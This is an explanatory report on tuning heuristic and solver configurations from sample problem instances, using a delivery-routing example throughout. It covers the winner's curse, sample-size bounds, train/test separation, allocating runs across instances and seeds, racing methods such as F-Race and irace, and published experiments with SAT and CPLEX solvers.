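# Tuning heuristics on a sample of problem instances: empirical risk and population risk

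## Average loss on a sample and expected loss on future instances

A delivery firm plans its vans' routes every morning. Finding the shortest routes for a few hundred addresses can take a computer far longer than the firm can wait, so the firm uses a heuristic, a procedure that quickly finds a good plan but does not guarantee the best one. One simple heuristic sends each van to the nearest address not yet on a route. Another starts from a rough plan and keeps swapping stops between vans as long as the total distance falls. Someone has to set the maximum number of swaps it may try. To choose a heuristic, the firm runs every version of each one on the orders from last month's 25 working days and adopts the version with the lowest average total distance.

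People tune heuristics in much the same way in many other fields, often with little else to guide them. *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (Gupta and Roughgarden, 2015) reports that CPLEX, a widely used commercial program for linear and integer optimisation, has 135 parameters, and that its manual advises users that they may need to experiment. The gains can be large. *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (Schede, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) cites a case in which automatic tuning cut a solver's time on one family of logic problems from 116 seconds to 6.3.

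The firm, however, cares about next month's driving, and last month's average is only an estimate of that. The quality of the estimate depends on the number of days, how much they differ from one another and, less obviously, how many versions of the heuristic the firm compared before choosing one.

### The quantities involved

An *instance* is one problem for a heuristic to solve, here one day's orders. A *configuration* is a heuristic with every parameter and design choice set, so limits of 500 and 1,000 swaps give two configurations of the swapping heuristic. The *loss* ℓ(θ, x) is a number that scores one run of configuration θ on instance x, and lower is better. For the firm, the loss is the fraction by which the routes are longer than the best known plan for that day, so 0.30 means 30% longer. Some authors use a score to maximise instead, which only reverses the signs. If a heuristic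 makes random choices, its loss varies between runs on the same instance, and the expectations below average over that variation too.

Future instances come from an *instance distribution* D, which describes how many customers will order, where they live and how often each pattern of orders turns up. Nobody can write D down. What the firm has is a sample of m instances x₁, …, xₘ from it, or so it hopes. Two averages follow:

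- population risk: R(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, x)], the expected loss of θ on an instance drawn from D;
- empirical risk: R̂(θ) = (1/m) · [ℓ(θ, x₁) + … + ℓ(θ, xₘ)], the average loss of θ on the training instances.

Schede and colleagues describe expected loss on future instances as the ideal objective and average loss on the sample as a proxy, which the tuner uses because the instance distribution D is unknown. Choosing the configuration with the lowest empirical risk is called *empirical risk minimisation*, a term from machine learning. Gupta and Roughgarden use the term for any procedure that returns a configuration with the best average performance on the sample, whether by brute force or by a cleverer method.

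The *generalisation gap* of a configuration θ is R(θ) − R̂(θ). The *excess risk* of the chosen configuration c is R(c) − R(b), where b is the available configuration with the lowest population risk. If c averaged 0.17 on last month's orders, but its expected loss is 0.30 and b's is 0.28, then the gap is 0.13 and the excess risk is 0.02. This gap is a serious problem for a manager who promised customers a delivery time based on the 0.17, but not for one who only wanted a good heuristic, since c is nearly as good as b.

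### Why the winner of a comparison looks too good

If the firm fixed a configuration θ before looking at the data, its average loss on the sample is an unbiased estimate of R(θ), because each term ℓ(θ, xᵢ) has expectation R(θ). The average will be too low in an easy month and too high in a hard one, but these errors average to zero over all possible samples. This is true whether the sample has 25 instances or one.

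Selection destroys this property. The winner has the lowest average partly because it is good and partly because the accidents of the sample went its way, and the firm cannot see how much it owes to each. The proof takes one line. Since c has the lowest empirical risk of all, R̂(c) ≤ R̂(b). The distribution alone determines b, whatever the sample, so R̂(b) is unbiased, and taking expectations gives

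E[R̂(c)] ≤ E[R̂(b)] = R(b) ≤ E[R(c)].

On average, the winning score therefore underestimates the expected loss of even the best available configuration, and the chosen configuration can be no better than that one. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same optimistic bias from Jensen's inequality, a general fact about averages of curved functions, and connects it with overfitting in machine learning. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, while statisticians and economists call it the winner's curse.

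*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among treatments after a randomised experiment, gives separate names to the two errors involved here. The "selective" winner's curse is the difference between the winner's measured score and its own true mean. The "global" winner's curse is the difference between that score and the true mean of the best option. In this report's terms, the selective error is the generalisation gap of c, the global error is R(b) − R̂(c), and the difference between them is the excess risk.

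An extreme case shows how large the bias can get. Suppose the firm compares 1,000 configurations, each with an expected loss of 0.30. The loss of each varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the errors of different configurations are independent. Over 25 days, each configuration's average loss has a standard error of 0.2/√25 = 0.04. If the errors are roughly normal, the lowest of the 1,000 averages will on average be about 3.24 standard errors below 0.30, or about 0.13. The firm will therefore choose a configuration with a sample loss near 0.17, though its expected loss on future days is still 0.30. The excess risk is zero because no other configuration has a lower expected loss.

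The bias grows slowly with the number of configurations. It would be about 0.06 with 10 equal configurations, 0.10 with 100, and 0.19 with a million. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of instances, so using 100 days instead of 25 would halve it. These estimates assume independent errors, which usually makes them too high. A firm that runs all configurations on the same days exposes them all to the same hard Mondays, and an error common to every configuration doesn't affect which one has the lowest average loss. If three quarters of the variance in each average were common in this way, the bias in the example would fall by half, to about 0.065.

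Real configurations differ in quality, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies AI systems that test changes to themselves, gives a formula for this case. When K candidates are measured on a fresh set of instances, the best score overstates that candidate's true gain by (1 − h²) · σ · κ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores across candidates, κ is the expected lead of the best of K standard normal draws (the 3.24 above), and h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true differences. If the true risks of the firm's 1,000 configurations have a standard deviation of 0.04, the same as the noise, then h² is one half and σ is about 0.057. The winner appears to beat the average configuration by 0.18, but its true lead is about 0.09. The configuration with the lowest true risk beats the average by about 0.13, so the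 firm's choice carries an excess risk of roughly 0.04.

The assumption of normal errors is also fairly optimistic. In *Automatic Algorithm Configuration based on Local Search* (2007), Hutter, Hoos and Stützle analysed the case where losses follow an exponential distribution, which they consider often a good approximation for the runtimes of search algorithms. If the tuner runs each of n equally good configurations only once, the lowest observed runtime is on average 1/n of their true mean runtime. With 1,000 configurations that all need ten seconds on average, the winner will typically seem to need about a hundredth of a second. The error grows with the number of configurations and the variance of the losses, and shrinks with more runs.

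A tuner who tries one change at a time can still accept harmful changes because of measurement noise. If a change makes the heuristic worse by an amount e, and the measurement has normal noise with standard deviation e, the change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates that in those cases the measurement is wrong by 1.53e on average, so the tuner accepts a harmful change that appears to help by about half as much as it actually hurts.

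Hutter and colleagues distinguish two consequences, which they credit the computer scientist Mauro Birattari with pointing out in 2004. *Overconfidence* means that the chosen configuration looks better on the training instances than it is on new ones. *Overtuning*, which is worse, means that further search lowers the empirical risk but raises the population risk of the configuration chosen. Suppose the firm has a configuration with a true loss of 0.28 and a measured loss of 0.25. If another hour of search finds one with a true loss of 0.35 and a measured loss of 0.20, the firm will switch to it and end up with a higher true loss. Overconfidence is normal when tuning on a finite sample, but overtuning requires an unlucky combination of true quality and noise.

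### How many instances are enough

The firm does not know in advance which configuration it will choose, so to rule out large errors it needs a statement that covers all of them at once. When the number of configurations, K, is finite, the firm can derive one with two standard tools from probability theory.

The first is Hoeffding's inequality. It applies to the average of m independent quantities that all lie between 0 and H, and it limits the probability that the average strays from its expectation. For one fixed configuration,

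P(|R̂(θ) − R(θ)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε²/H²).

The probability of an error as large as ε thus falls exponentially in the number of instances. The union bound then extends this to the whole list: the probability that at least one of several bad events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. With K configurations, the probability that any of them has an empirical risk off by ε or more is at most 2K · exp(−2mε²/H²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for m gives

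m ≥ (H²/2ε²) · ln(2K/δ).

With that many instances, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every configuration's empirical risk lies within ε of its population risk. This property is called *uniform convergence*. Because the bound holds for all configurations at once, it also holds for the one that tuning selects.

In this example, losses lie between 0 and 1, the error is ε = 0.05, and the failure probability is δ = 0.05. The firm gathers 25 instances a month, or 300 a year.

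| Configurations compared (K) | Instances that suffice | Time the firm needs to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | about 2.5 years |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | about 7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 | almost 12 years |

The required number of instances depends on the number of configurations, K, only through its logarithm, so each tenfold increase in K adds about 460 instances. Precision has a larger effect, because halving ε quadruples the requirement, from 2,120 to 8,478 instances for 1,000 configurations.

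From uniform convergence to a guarantee about the choice itself is a short step. Whenever all the errors are at most ε,

R(c) ≤ R̂(c) + ε ≤ R̂(b) + ε ≤ R(b) + 2ε.

The first and last inequalities use uniform convergence, for c and for b, and the middle one holds because c had the lowest average loss on the sample. The excess risk is therefore at most 2ε. The factor of two covers the worst case, in which c's average loss on the sample is ε below its expected loss and that of the best configuration, b, is ε above. Gupta and Roughgarden state this result for any procedure that minimises empirical risk and extend it to infinite families of configurations, where the pseudo-dimension, a measure of the family's richness, replaces ln K.

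The union bound has to cover every configuration the search could have returned, so K can be larger than the number of configurations tried. A search that uses early results to decide where to look next could have ended up at a different configuration on another sample. Hutter and colleagues tuned SAT4J, a program that looks for an assignment of true and false values satisfying a logic formula, over a space of 567,000 configurations. A guided search may visit only 200 of them, but K is still 567,000, and the bound requires 3,388 instances at the tolerances above. If the tuner had drawn 200 configurations at random before seeing any results, K would be 200 and 1,798 instances would be enough. The problem is worst for a planner at the delivery firm who studies last month's 25 days and then writes a new rule to suit them, because K must then include every rule she might have written.

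The derivation rests on assumptions that the firm may not meet. The instances must be independent, but consecutive working days hardly are. A week of snow or a sales promotion affects several days together, so 25 days carry less information than 25 independent draws would. H must also be finite, which is true for a fractional excess length capped at 1 but not for a runtime without a time limit. Most importantly, the sample must come from the distribution the firm will face in use. *Tuning metaheuristics by sequential optimization of regression models* (2018) points out that the instances used for tuning are usually not the ones relevant in practice, though tuning methods assume they are representative. When that assumption fails, a problem known as distribution shift, adding more unrepresentative instances will not help. The table gives the firm reason to worry about this, because after seven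 years of collecting orders, the oldest ones may no longer reflect the current town and customer base.

The bound gives a sufficient number of instances, but fewer may be enough. If all the configurations are equally good, for example, a single instance gives an excess risk of zero. With 1,000 configurations and 25 days, solving the formula for ε gives 0.46, an error so large that the bound gives almost no information about a loss between 0 and 1. If we instead use the actual standard deviation of 0.2 and treat the errors as normal, all 1,000 averages are within about 0.16 of the expected losses with the same 95% probability, and only about 264 instances are needed to reduce the error to 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it must also hold for the most widely spread losses possible between 0 and H, which here have a standard deviation of 0.5. The union bound loosens the result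 further by adding the failure probabilities as if no two configurations ever failed on the same sample, although similar configurations usually do.

A better general formula could improve on this only to a limited extent. Blum and Sharma (2025), in the course notes *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, apply the same two tools to infinite families of yes-or-no classifiers and obtain a bound with an extra factor of ln(1/ε). They report that a sharper analysis removes this factor, and that the resulting bound, in which the number of instances grows with 1/ε² and ln(1/δ) much as it does above, is optimal up to constant factors. Any large saving therefore has to come from knowing something about the particular losses or family of heuristics. The firm can reasonably hope for such a saving in practice, but it should be able to state what it knows about the losses or heuristics that would justify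 it.

### Training, validation and test instances

A much easier way to get a reliable estimate of the chosen configuration's risk is to test it on instances that had no part in the choice. Because c is fixed before it is tested on those instances, its average loss on them is again unbiased, and K is 1 however many configurations the search tried. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 such instances are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the normal approximation gives about 62.

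In machine learning terms, the *training set* holds the instances on which the search compares configurations. The *validation set* is used for decisions after the search, such as which of several finalists to keep or when the search should have stopped. The *test set* gives the final estimate, after the last decision. The firm also selects on the validation score, so that score can't replace a test score. If 20 equally good finalists are compared on 25 fresh days, with independent errors as before, the one with the best score will still look about 0.07 better than it is. A test score becomes too optimistic in the same way once somebody looks at it, changes the heuristic and tests again on the same set.

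Metaheuristics are general search recipes, such as evolutionary algorithms and ant colony optimisation, which a user adapts to a particular problem. Several methodological papers had criticised how operations researchers tested them when Birattari, Zlochin and Dorigo (2006) argued, in *Towards a theory of practice in metaheuristics design*, that evaluating a metaheuristic is very similar to evaluating a learning method. They treated the class of instances as a probability distribution and tuning as the counterpart of training, so the separation of training and test data carries over to metaheuristics. Of the principles they proposed, they singled out a clear separation between the instances used for tuning and those used for evaluation as particularly important for a proper assessment.

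The earlier figures show how comparing heuristics by their tuning scores can mislead. Suppose one research group publishes a heuristic with 1,000 possible configurations and another publishes one with 10, all the configurations are equally good, and both groups report their best average loss on the same 25 tuning instances. The first heuristic will look better by about 0.07, only because it had more chances to be lucky. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving every method in a comparison the same tuning budget, which removes this unfairness. Tuning scores would still not be safe to compare, because a heuristic whose losses vary twice as much from instance to instance gains twice as much from selection at the same budget. Using separate test instances for the comparison deals with both problems.

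If the tuning instances are the only ones that will ever need solving, the empirical risk seems to be the quantity of interest. It also seems possible to draw valid conclusions from the tuning instances themselves, provided one corrects for the selection. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, offer a method for making valid statements of uncertainty about the best-looking candidate. It allows any dependence between candidates and adapts to the strength of the selection bias. Such a correction fixes the forecast of the chosen candidate's performance but does not necessarily lead to a better choice. *Valuing Winners* makes a related criticism, that most of the literature on such corrections does not address whether they serve the decision-maker's goal.

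Holding instances back leaves fewer for tuning. *ParamILS* (2014), a paper on an automatic tuning program of that name, describes experiments that used half of the available instances for training and the other half only for testing. A similar split would leave the delivery firm 12 or 13 of its 25 days for choosing among 1,000 configurations. The standard error of each training average would rise from 0.04 to nearly 0.06, and the forecast for the chosen configuration, though unbiased, would be uncertain by about 0.11 in either direction. If the firm waited another month before choosing, it could tune on all 25 days and test on the next 25.

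## Dividing a fixed number of runs between instances and repetitions

Many heuristics make random choices. The delivery firm's swapping heuristic, for example, may pick at random which two stops to exchange, so two runs on the same day's orders with different random seeds can end with different routes. If the firm has computing time for N runs of a configuration, it can do one run on each of N days or several runs on each of fewer days. The average loss is an unbiased estimate of the population risk either way, but the two estimates differ in precision.

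### Variance from seeds and variance from instances

Write the loss of run j on instance i as R + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ. Here R is the population risk, aᵢ is the extra difficulty of instance i for this configuration, and eᵢⱼ is the luck of the seed. Let A be the variance of aᵢ over the instance distribution (the across-instance variance) and W the average variance of eᵢⱼ on a single instance (the within-instance variance). If the firm makes nᵢ runs on instance i, the average of all N losses misses R by

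(1/N) · [Σ nᵢaᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ].

The N seed errors are independent, so together they add NW to the variance of the bracket. The instance effect aᵢ enters nᵢ times with the same value each time, so it adds nᵢ²A. Dividing by N² gives

variance of the estimate = W/N + (Σnᵢ²/N²) · A.

Suppose that W = 4 and A = 1, with losses measured in units of ten percentage points, and that the firm can do 100 runs.

| Division of 100 runs | Part from seeds | Part from instances | Variance |
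|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run on each of 100 days | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 4 runs on each of 25 days | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 10 runs on each of 10 days | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 100 runs on a single day | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Running on a new day reduces the variance more than repeating a run on the same day, even though seeds cause four fifths of the variance of a single run here. A run on a new day also uses a new seed, so it helps average out the variation from both days and seeds. With ten days, no number of repetitions could bring the variance below 0.10.

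Mauro Birattari concluded in a 2004 technical report that, for a fixed number of runs N, one run on each of N different instances gives the smallest variance. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020) write in *On Performance Estimation in Automatic Algorithm Configuration* that his result guided the design of later tuning programs, including ParamILS, SMAC and irace.

The rule assumes that adding a new instance takes no more time than another run on an old one. But the firm measures loss against the best known plan for each day, and finding that plan may take hours. If preparing an instance takes as long as s runs, the variance for a given total time is smallest with √(sW/A) runs per instance. With W = 4 and A = 1, ten runs per day is the best choice when preparing a day takes as long as 25 runs.

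Campelo and Wanner (2020), in *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms*, accept Birattari's rule for estimating a mean over a class of problems, but object that it gives very little information about how a heuristic behaves on any single instance. With one run per day, the firm can't tell whether a bad Monday came from the orders or from the seed, and it can't estimate W and A separately. A planner who wants to know which kinds of day the heuristic handles badly needs repetitions. Campelo and Wanner add them one at a time. On each instance, they give the next run to the heuristic that contributes most to the largest standard error, and they stop when every difference of interest is precise enough. When they compare two heuristics by simple differences, they need the fewest runs if the ratio of runs equals the ratio of the heuristics' standard deviations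 on that instance.

*Learning to Assess the Reliability of Number-of-Runs Estimation in Stochastic Optimization* (Gjorgjieva, Tuba and Eftimov, 2026) reports that benchmark studies usually just fix the number of runs per instance in advance, for example at 15, 25, 30 or 50. An existing adaptive rule instead stops once the results on an instance look roughly symmetric. It saves about half of the runs, but in some cases its estimate of the number needed is off by 5–25%. Gjorgjieva and colleagues trained classifiers to flag those cases, but only 64 of 132 settings yielded one that met their accuracy criteria.

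Repeated runs on the same instance don't count as extra instances. With 40 runs on each of 25 days, the firm has 1,000 results, and if it treats them as independent, it will calculate the variance of the mean as 5/1,000 = 0.005. The true variance is 4/1,000 + 1/25 = 0.044, so the firm would report about a third of the real standard error. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication.

### Spreading runs over a fixed set of instances

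Birattari's analysis assumed an unlimited supply of instances. Liu and colleagues extended it to a fixed set of m instances and proved that the tuner should spread the N runs as evenly as possible, so that no two instances differ by more than one run. If one day has at least two more runs than another, moving a run from the first to the second lowers Σnᵢ² and leaves everything else unchanged. When N is a multiple of m, the variance becomes W/N + A/m. For the firm's 25 days, the variance is 0.08 with 100 runs and 0.044 with 1,000, and it never falls below 0.04 however many runs the firm makes.

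These variances apply to a configuration that the firm fixed beforehand. To cover whichever configuration tuning selects, Liu and colleagues combine the union bound with Bernstein's inequality, which takes account of the variance of the losses as well as their range H. With K configurations and evenly spread runs, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every configuration satisfies

R(θ) − R̂(θ) ≤ 2H · ln(K/δ)/(3m) + √(2 · ln(K/δ) · (W/N + A/m)),

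where W and A are those of the configuration with the largest variance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the firm's variances are W = 0.04 and A = 0.01. With 1,000 configurations, δ = 0.05 and one run per instance, the bound falls to 0.05 at 633 instances, whereas the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,981.

With only 25 instances, the new bound is 0.46, which is no longer better than Hoeffding's 0.45, because the first term alone is 0.26. Repetitions don't affect that term, so making 40 runs on each day instead of one lowers the bound only to 0.36. The firm would also have to know W and A, which it can only estimate from the same few days.

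When parameters are real numbers, K is infinite. For this case Liu and colleagues assume that the h parameters lie in a ball of radius B and that the loss changes by at most L times the distance between two configurations. A finite grid then contains a neighbour of every configuration with almost the same loss on every instance, and the union bound has to cover only the grid. The logarithm of the grid's size grows in proportion to h. Liu and colleagues arrive at the bound

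√((V/N) · [h · ln(12LB) + ln(1/δ) + (h/2) · ln(N/V)]), with V = 8(W + A · Σnᵢ²/N) + 4nH/3,

where n is the largest number of runs on any one instance. For ten parameters, LB = 1 and the firm's variances, the bound reaches 0.05 only at about 55,000 instances. They call the smoothness assumption mild, because similar settings should behave alike. Many heuristics violate it, since a tiny change in a parameter can reverse one early decision and thereby alter the whole solution.

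The experiments covered four tuning problems. One comes from answer set programming, in which a user describes a problem as logical rules and a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy them. The captime is the time limit after which a run stops and counts as a failure.

| Solver | Problem | Parameters | Instances | Captime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATenstein | satisfiability of logic formulas | 54 | 500 | 5 s |
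| clasp | answer set programming | 98 | 120 | 25 s |
| LKH | travelling salesman, 400 cities | 23 | 250 | 10 s |
| LKH | travelling salesman, 1,000 cities | 23 | 250 | 10 s |

For each problem, Liu and colleagues ran the default configuration and 499 random ones five times each on every instance, making 2.8 million runs in all. The loss was the runtime, with a failure counted as ten times the captime. For each setting, they drew training and test instances from the stored results 2,500 times, and used a configuration's average loss on the test instances in place of its population risk.

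Spreading the runs evenly across instances gave the smallest error overall. It did better than making five runs on an instance before moving to the next, and better than picking an instance at random for every run, and its advantage was largest when there were few runs. The error became low and stable once the number of runs reached about half the number of training instances, which for the satisfiability problem means about 125 runs with 250 training instances. The error probably levels off partly because the average on the test instances has its own sampling error, which extra training runs cannot remove.

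The largest error over all configurations also grew with K and shrank with N and m, roughly as the finite bound predicts. This is weaker evidence because Liu and colleagues fitted two free constants to each curve. The error of the configuration with the best training score followed similar curves, but that configuration was chosen from at most 500, most of them random. A guided search over a much larger space could behave differently.

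### Comparing configurations on the same instances

To choose between two configurations, the firm mainly needs to estimate the difference between their risks. If it runs both on the same days, errors common to both cancel, and only the variance of the daily differences matters. That variance is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two losses and ρ is their correlation. For two deterministic heuristics whose losses each have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.875, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the firm ran the heuristics on separate days, the variance of a difference would be eight times as large.

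The variation from independent seeds doesn't cancel in this way. In the earlier example with W = 4 and A = 1, if two randomised configurations are run once each on separate days, the difference between their results has a variance of 10. Running them on the same day can lower this only to 8.

Before a comparison, the firm should settle the smallest difference Δ that matters to it. It also chooses a significance level α, the probability of declaring a difference when none exists, and a power, the probability of detecting a true difference of size Δ. If σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and their average is roughly normal, the number of instances must be at least

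m = (z₁ + z₂)² · (σ/Δ)²,

where z₁ and z₂ are the points of the standard normal distribution for 1 − α/2 and for the power. With σ = 0.1, Δ = 0.02, 5% significance and 80% power, this is (1.960 + 0.842)² · 25, or about 197 instances. The firm would need eight months to collect them. If it tried the two heuristics on separate days, each would need about 1,570 days.

With only 25 days, a significance test would detect a difference of 0.02 just 17% of the time. The low detection rate is less of a problem for tuning. If the firm has to adopt one of the two heuristics anyway and takes the one with the lower average, it picks the better one with a probability of about 84%, and a wrong pick makes its expected result only 0.02 worse. Passing a significance test requires much stronger evidence than choosing the lower average, and the test suits a researcher who wants to publish a claim better than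 a firm that has to plan its routes.

Campelo and Wanner do the calculation with Student's t distribution, which allows for the fact that σ is itself an estimate and slightly raises the number of instances needed. Their main concern is experiments with many comparisons. Comparing every pair of five algorithms takes ten tests, and if all five are equally good and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% level is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. If the firm used it to compare 1,000 configurations with its current one, it would need about 600 instances instead of 197. Holm's method is less strict. It orders the tests from strongest evidence to weakest, applies the Bonferroni threshold to the first and loosens the threshold for each one after it, stopping at the first test that is not significant.

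Campelo and Wanner studied a scheduling heuristic that improves its solutions with six kinds of random move. They compared the full heuristic with 21 variants that lacked one or two of the moves. They needed 57 of the 200 available instances to detect differences of half a standard deviation with an average power of 80%. Twelve variants were significantly worse. Every variant without the "task move" lost around 50% or more in performance, while removing any of three other moves, alone or in pairs, made no significant difference. A follow-up on all 200 instances could detect differences half as large and again found no effect of those three moves. It isn't a fully independent confirmation, because the 200 instances included the original 57.

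### Racing and repeated testing

Running every configuration on every instance wastes most of the budget on poor ones. Birattari, Stützle and colleagues, in *A Racing Algorithm for Configuring Metaheuristics* (2002), proposed F-Race, which drops configurations as the evidence against them builds up. Each step has four parts:

1. F-Race draws a new instance and runs every surviving configuration on it once.
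2. It ranks the survivors on that instance, with rank 1 for the lowest loss, and adds each rank to the configuration's total.
3. It applies the Friedman test, which checks whether the totals differ more than they would if every ordering were equally likely.
4. If they do, it compares each survivor with the one that has the best total and drops those that are significantly worse.

The race ends when one configuration is left or the budget runs out. For q survivors with rank totals Rⱼ after t instances, and no ties, the Friedman statistic is

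T = 12/(t · q · (q + 1)) · Σ(Rⱼ − t(q + 1)/2)².

If three configurations finish in the same order on the first two instances, T is 4, below the 5% threshold of 5.99. A third instance with the same order raises T to 6, just enough to reject. Ranking within each instance also makes the comparison paired, so a hard instance cannot raise one configuration's total relative to another's just by raising all the losses.

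Birattari and colleagues compared F-Race with two races based on paired t-tests, using 256 configurations of an ant colony heuristic for the travelling salesman problem. They ran each configuration once on each of 400 instances, then simulated 1,000 races by reshuffling the stored results. Each race had a budget of 1,280 runs, enough to try every configuration on only five instances.

| Race | Configurations left at the end | Instances each had run on |
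|---|---|---|
| F-Race | 7.9 | 77.9 |
| t-tests without correction | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| t-tests with Bonferroni correction | 253.8 | 5 |

The configurations that F-Race chose did significantly better on ten unseen instances per race than those chosen by either of the other methods. Birattari and colleagues also ran all 256 configurations on as many instances as F-Race had used, which took about 19,950 runs per race. They found no significant difference in quality between the configurations chosen this way and those chosen by F-Race. This suggests that dropping configurations early did little harm here, though it doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good.

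F-Race can drop configurations early because it tests again after every instance, but this repeated testing raises the error rate. Suppose two configurations are equally good and their differences are normally distributed. A single 5% test will wrongly separate them 5% of the time, but at least one of ten such tests, run after every 5 instances up to 50, will do so about 19% of the time. Campelo and Takahashi (2018), in *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison*, criticise earlier methods that keep adding runs and testing again without correcting for this.

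The comparison with the current leader is another source of error. The Friedman test limits false alarms while all surviving configurations are equally good, but one clearly bad configuration can be enough to make it reject. F-Race then compares every other surviving configuration with a leader whose lead is partly luck. Among 100 equally good configurations with independent normal errors, the best average is typically 2.5 standard errors better than the mean, and a 5% test against it would drop about 40% of the others.

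Dropping a configuration that is no better than the leader does no harm. If the race drops the best one, the loss is the difference between it and the best survivor, which is usually small when the race has many good configurations. Protecting every one of 1,000 configurations at each of 50 tests with the union bound leaves each test an error probability of one in a million, and the race would then need about six times as many instances to drop a given configuration. The Bonferroni race in the experiment eliminated only about two configurations before its budget ran out.

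F-Race can choose only among the configurations it starts with. Balaprakash, Birattari and Stützle (2007), in *Improvement Strategies for the F-Race algorithm*, added iterative refinement, and irace builds on that method. López-Ibáñez, Pérez Cáceres and colleagues (2025), in *The irace Package*, describe irace as a general tool for tuning optimisation algorithms. The program first races a random set of configurations. It then draws new ones from probability distributions built around the survivors, races them together with the survivors, and repeats these two steps until the budget runs out. According to the irace user guide, the default number of rounds for p parameters is 2 + log₂ p, rounded down, so a solver with 23 parameters gets six rounds.

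In each race, irace runs its first statistical test after five instances and another after each further instance, at a 95% confidence level. *An Analysis of Parameters of irace* reports that such settings originally came from rules of thumb and intuition about tuning. The user guide advises against correcting for multiple comparisons, because corrections usually make the tests too strict and the search stagnates.

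An "elitist" rule offsets some of the resulting risk. A configuration that survived an earlier race cannot be eliminated until its challengers have run on every instance it has already run on, so five lucky results are not enough for a new configuration to displace one tested on fifty instances. At the end, irace uses any leftover runs to test the best configurations on new instances where possible. The firm would still need separate test days to forecast the winning configuration's loss.

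The choice of test also determines what irace selects for. The Friedman test uses ranks, which don't reflect the size of the differences that the population risk depends on. If one configuration is better by 0.01 on nine days out of ten and worse by 0.30 on the tenth, the Friedman test will eventually favour it, even though its average loss is 0.021 higher. The user guide recommends the t-test, which compares averages, for tuning runtimes and whenever the goal is the best average cost, but the Friedman test is still the default for solution costs.

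## Satisfiability and integer-programming solvers tuned on few instances

The variances and correlations in the delivery firm's examples were convenient assumptions. For a real solver, they depend on how its configurations behave on different instances, and measuring them takes a very large number of runs. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Tradeoffs in the Empirical Evaluation of Competing Algorithm Designs*, used more than six million runs of three solvers to study how misleading tuning scores can be.

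### The runtime matrix

Two of the solvers, SATenstein and Spear, work on the satisfiability of logic formulas. SATenstein starts from a complete assignment of true and false values and keeps changing parts of it, while Spear searches a tree of partial assignments. The third solver, CPLEX, handles mixed-integer programs, which ask for the best value of a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Hutter and colleagues varied 41 parameters of SATenstein, 26 of Spear and 63 of CPLEX. Even the solver with the fewest possible configurations has almost five trillion, so they took each solver's default configuration and 999 random ones, and ran each of the 1,000 once on every instance of two benchmark sets.

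The loss was the runtime, with a failure again counted as ten times the captime. The average of these losses is the *penalised average runtime*, or PAR. With a captime of 5 seconds, three runs that take 1, 2 and 3 seconds and a fourth that fails have a PAR of (1 + 2 + 3 + 50)/4 = 14 seconds. The factor of ten is a compromise between a factor of one, which would treat a failure as if the solver had finished at the captime, and a huge factor, which would rank configurations almost entirely by how many instances they solve. Factors of 1 and 100 gave very similar results.

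| Solver | Instances | Number | Captime | PAR of the default | Lowest PAR of the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATenstein | quasigroup completion (QCP) | 2,000 | 5 s | 10.19 s | 0.21 s |
| SATenstein | graph colouring (SWGCP) | 2,000 | 5 s | 21.02 s | 0.043 s |
| Spear | bounded model checking (IBM) | 100 | 300 s | 1,393 s | 823 s |
| Spear | software verification (SWV) | 100 | 300 s | 466 s | 1.90 s |
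| CPLEX | combinatorial auctions (Regions100) | 2,000 | 5 s | 1.76 s | 0.86 s |
| CPLEX | a mixture of problems (ORLIB) | 140 | 300 s | 74.4 s | 54.1 s |

For each of these six scenarios, the runtimes form a matrix with a row for every configuration and a column for every instance. Once the matrix exists, anyone can simulate tuning thousands of times without running the solver again. Each simulation had four steps:

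1. Draw half of the instances at random as the test set.
2. Draw N training instances from the other half.
3. Start with the default configuration and add random ones until their runs on the training instances use up a time budget, or until all 1,000 are in.
4. Choose the configuration with the lowest PAR on the training instances, and look up its PAR on the test instances.

Hutter and colleagues averaged the results of 1,000 simulations at each of a series of increasing budgets, which gave a training curve and a test curve. A gap between the curves means overconfidence, and a test curve that rises with the budget means overtuning. The simulations probably understate both problems, because they add configurations at random, whereas a real tuner favours those that perform well on the training instances, and because they draw the training and test instances from the same set, so there is no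 distribution shift.

### Results with ten training instances

With ten training instances, three scenarios showed clear overconfidence: CPLEX on ORLIB, SATenstein on graph colouring and Spear on software verification. The first two also showed overtuning, where trying more configurations eventually led to a worse choice.

ORLIB was the worst case. Even with 70 instances, half of the whole set, the simulated tuner chose a configuration that did worse than the default on the test instances. Yet the pool contained a configuration with a PAR of 54.1 seconds on the full set, against 74.4 for the default. Hutter and colleagues conclude that 70 instances were too few to identify it. But its lead could come from a single failed run, which can add as much as 3,000/140 = 21.4 seconds to the average over 140 instances, about the whole difference between the two configurations. The 54.1 is also the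 lowest of 1,000 averages, so it benefits from the winner's bias, and the pool may have held nothing that would beat the default on new instances.

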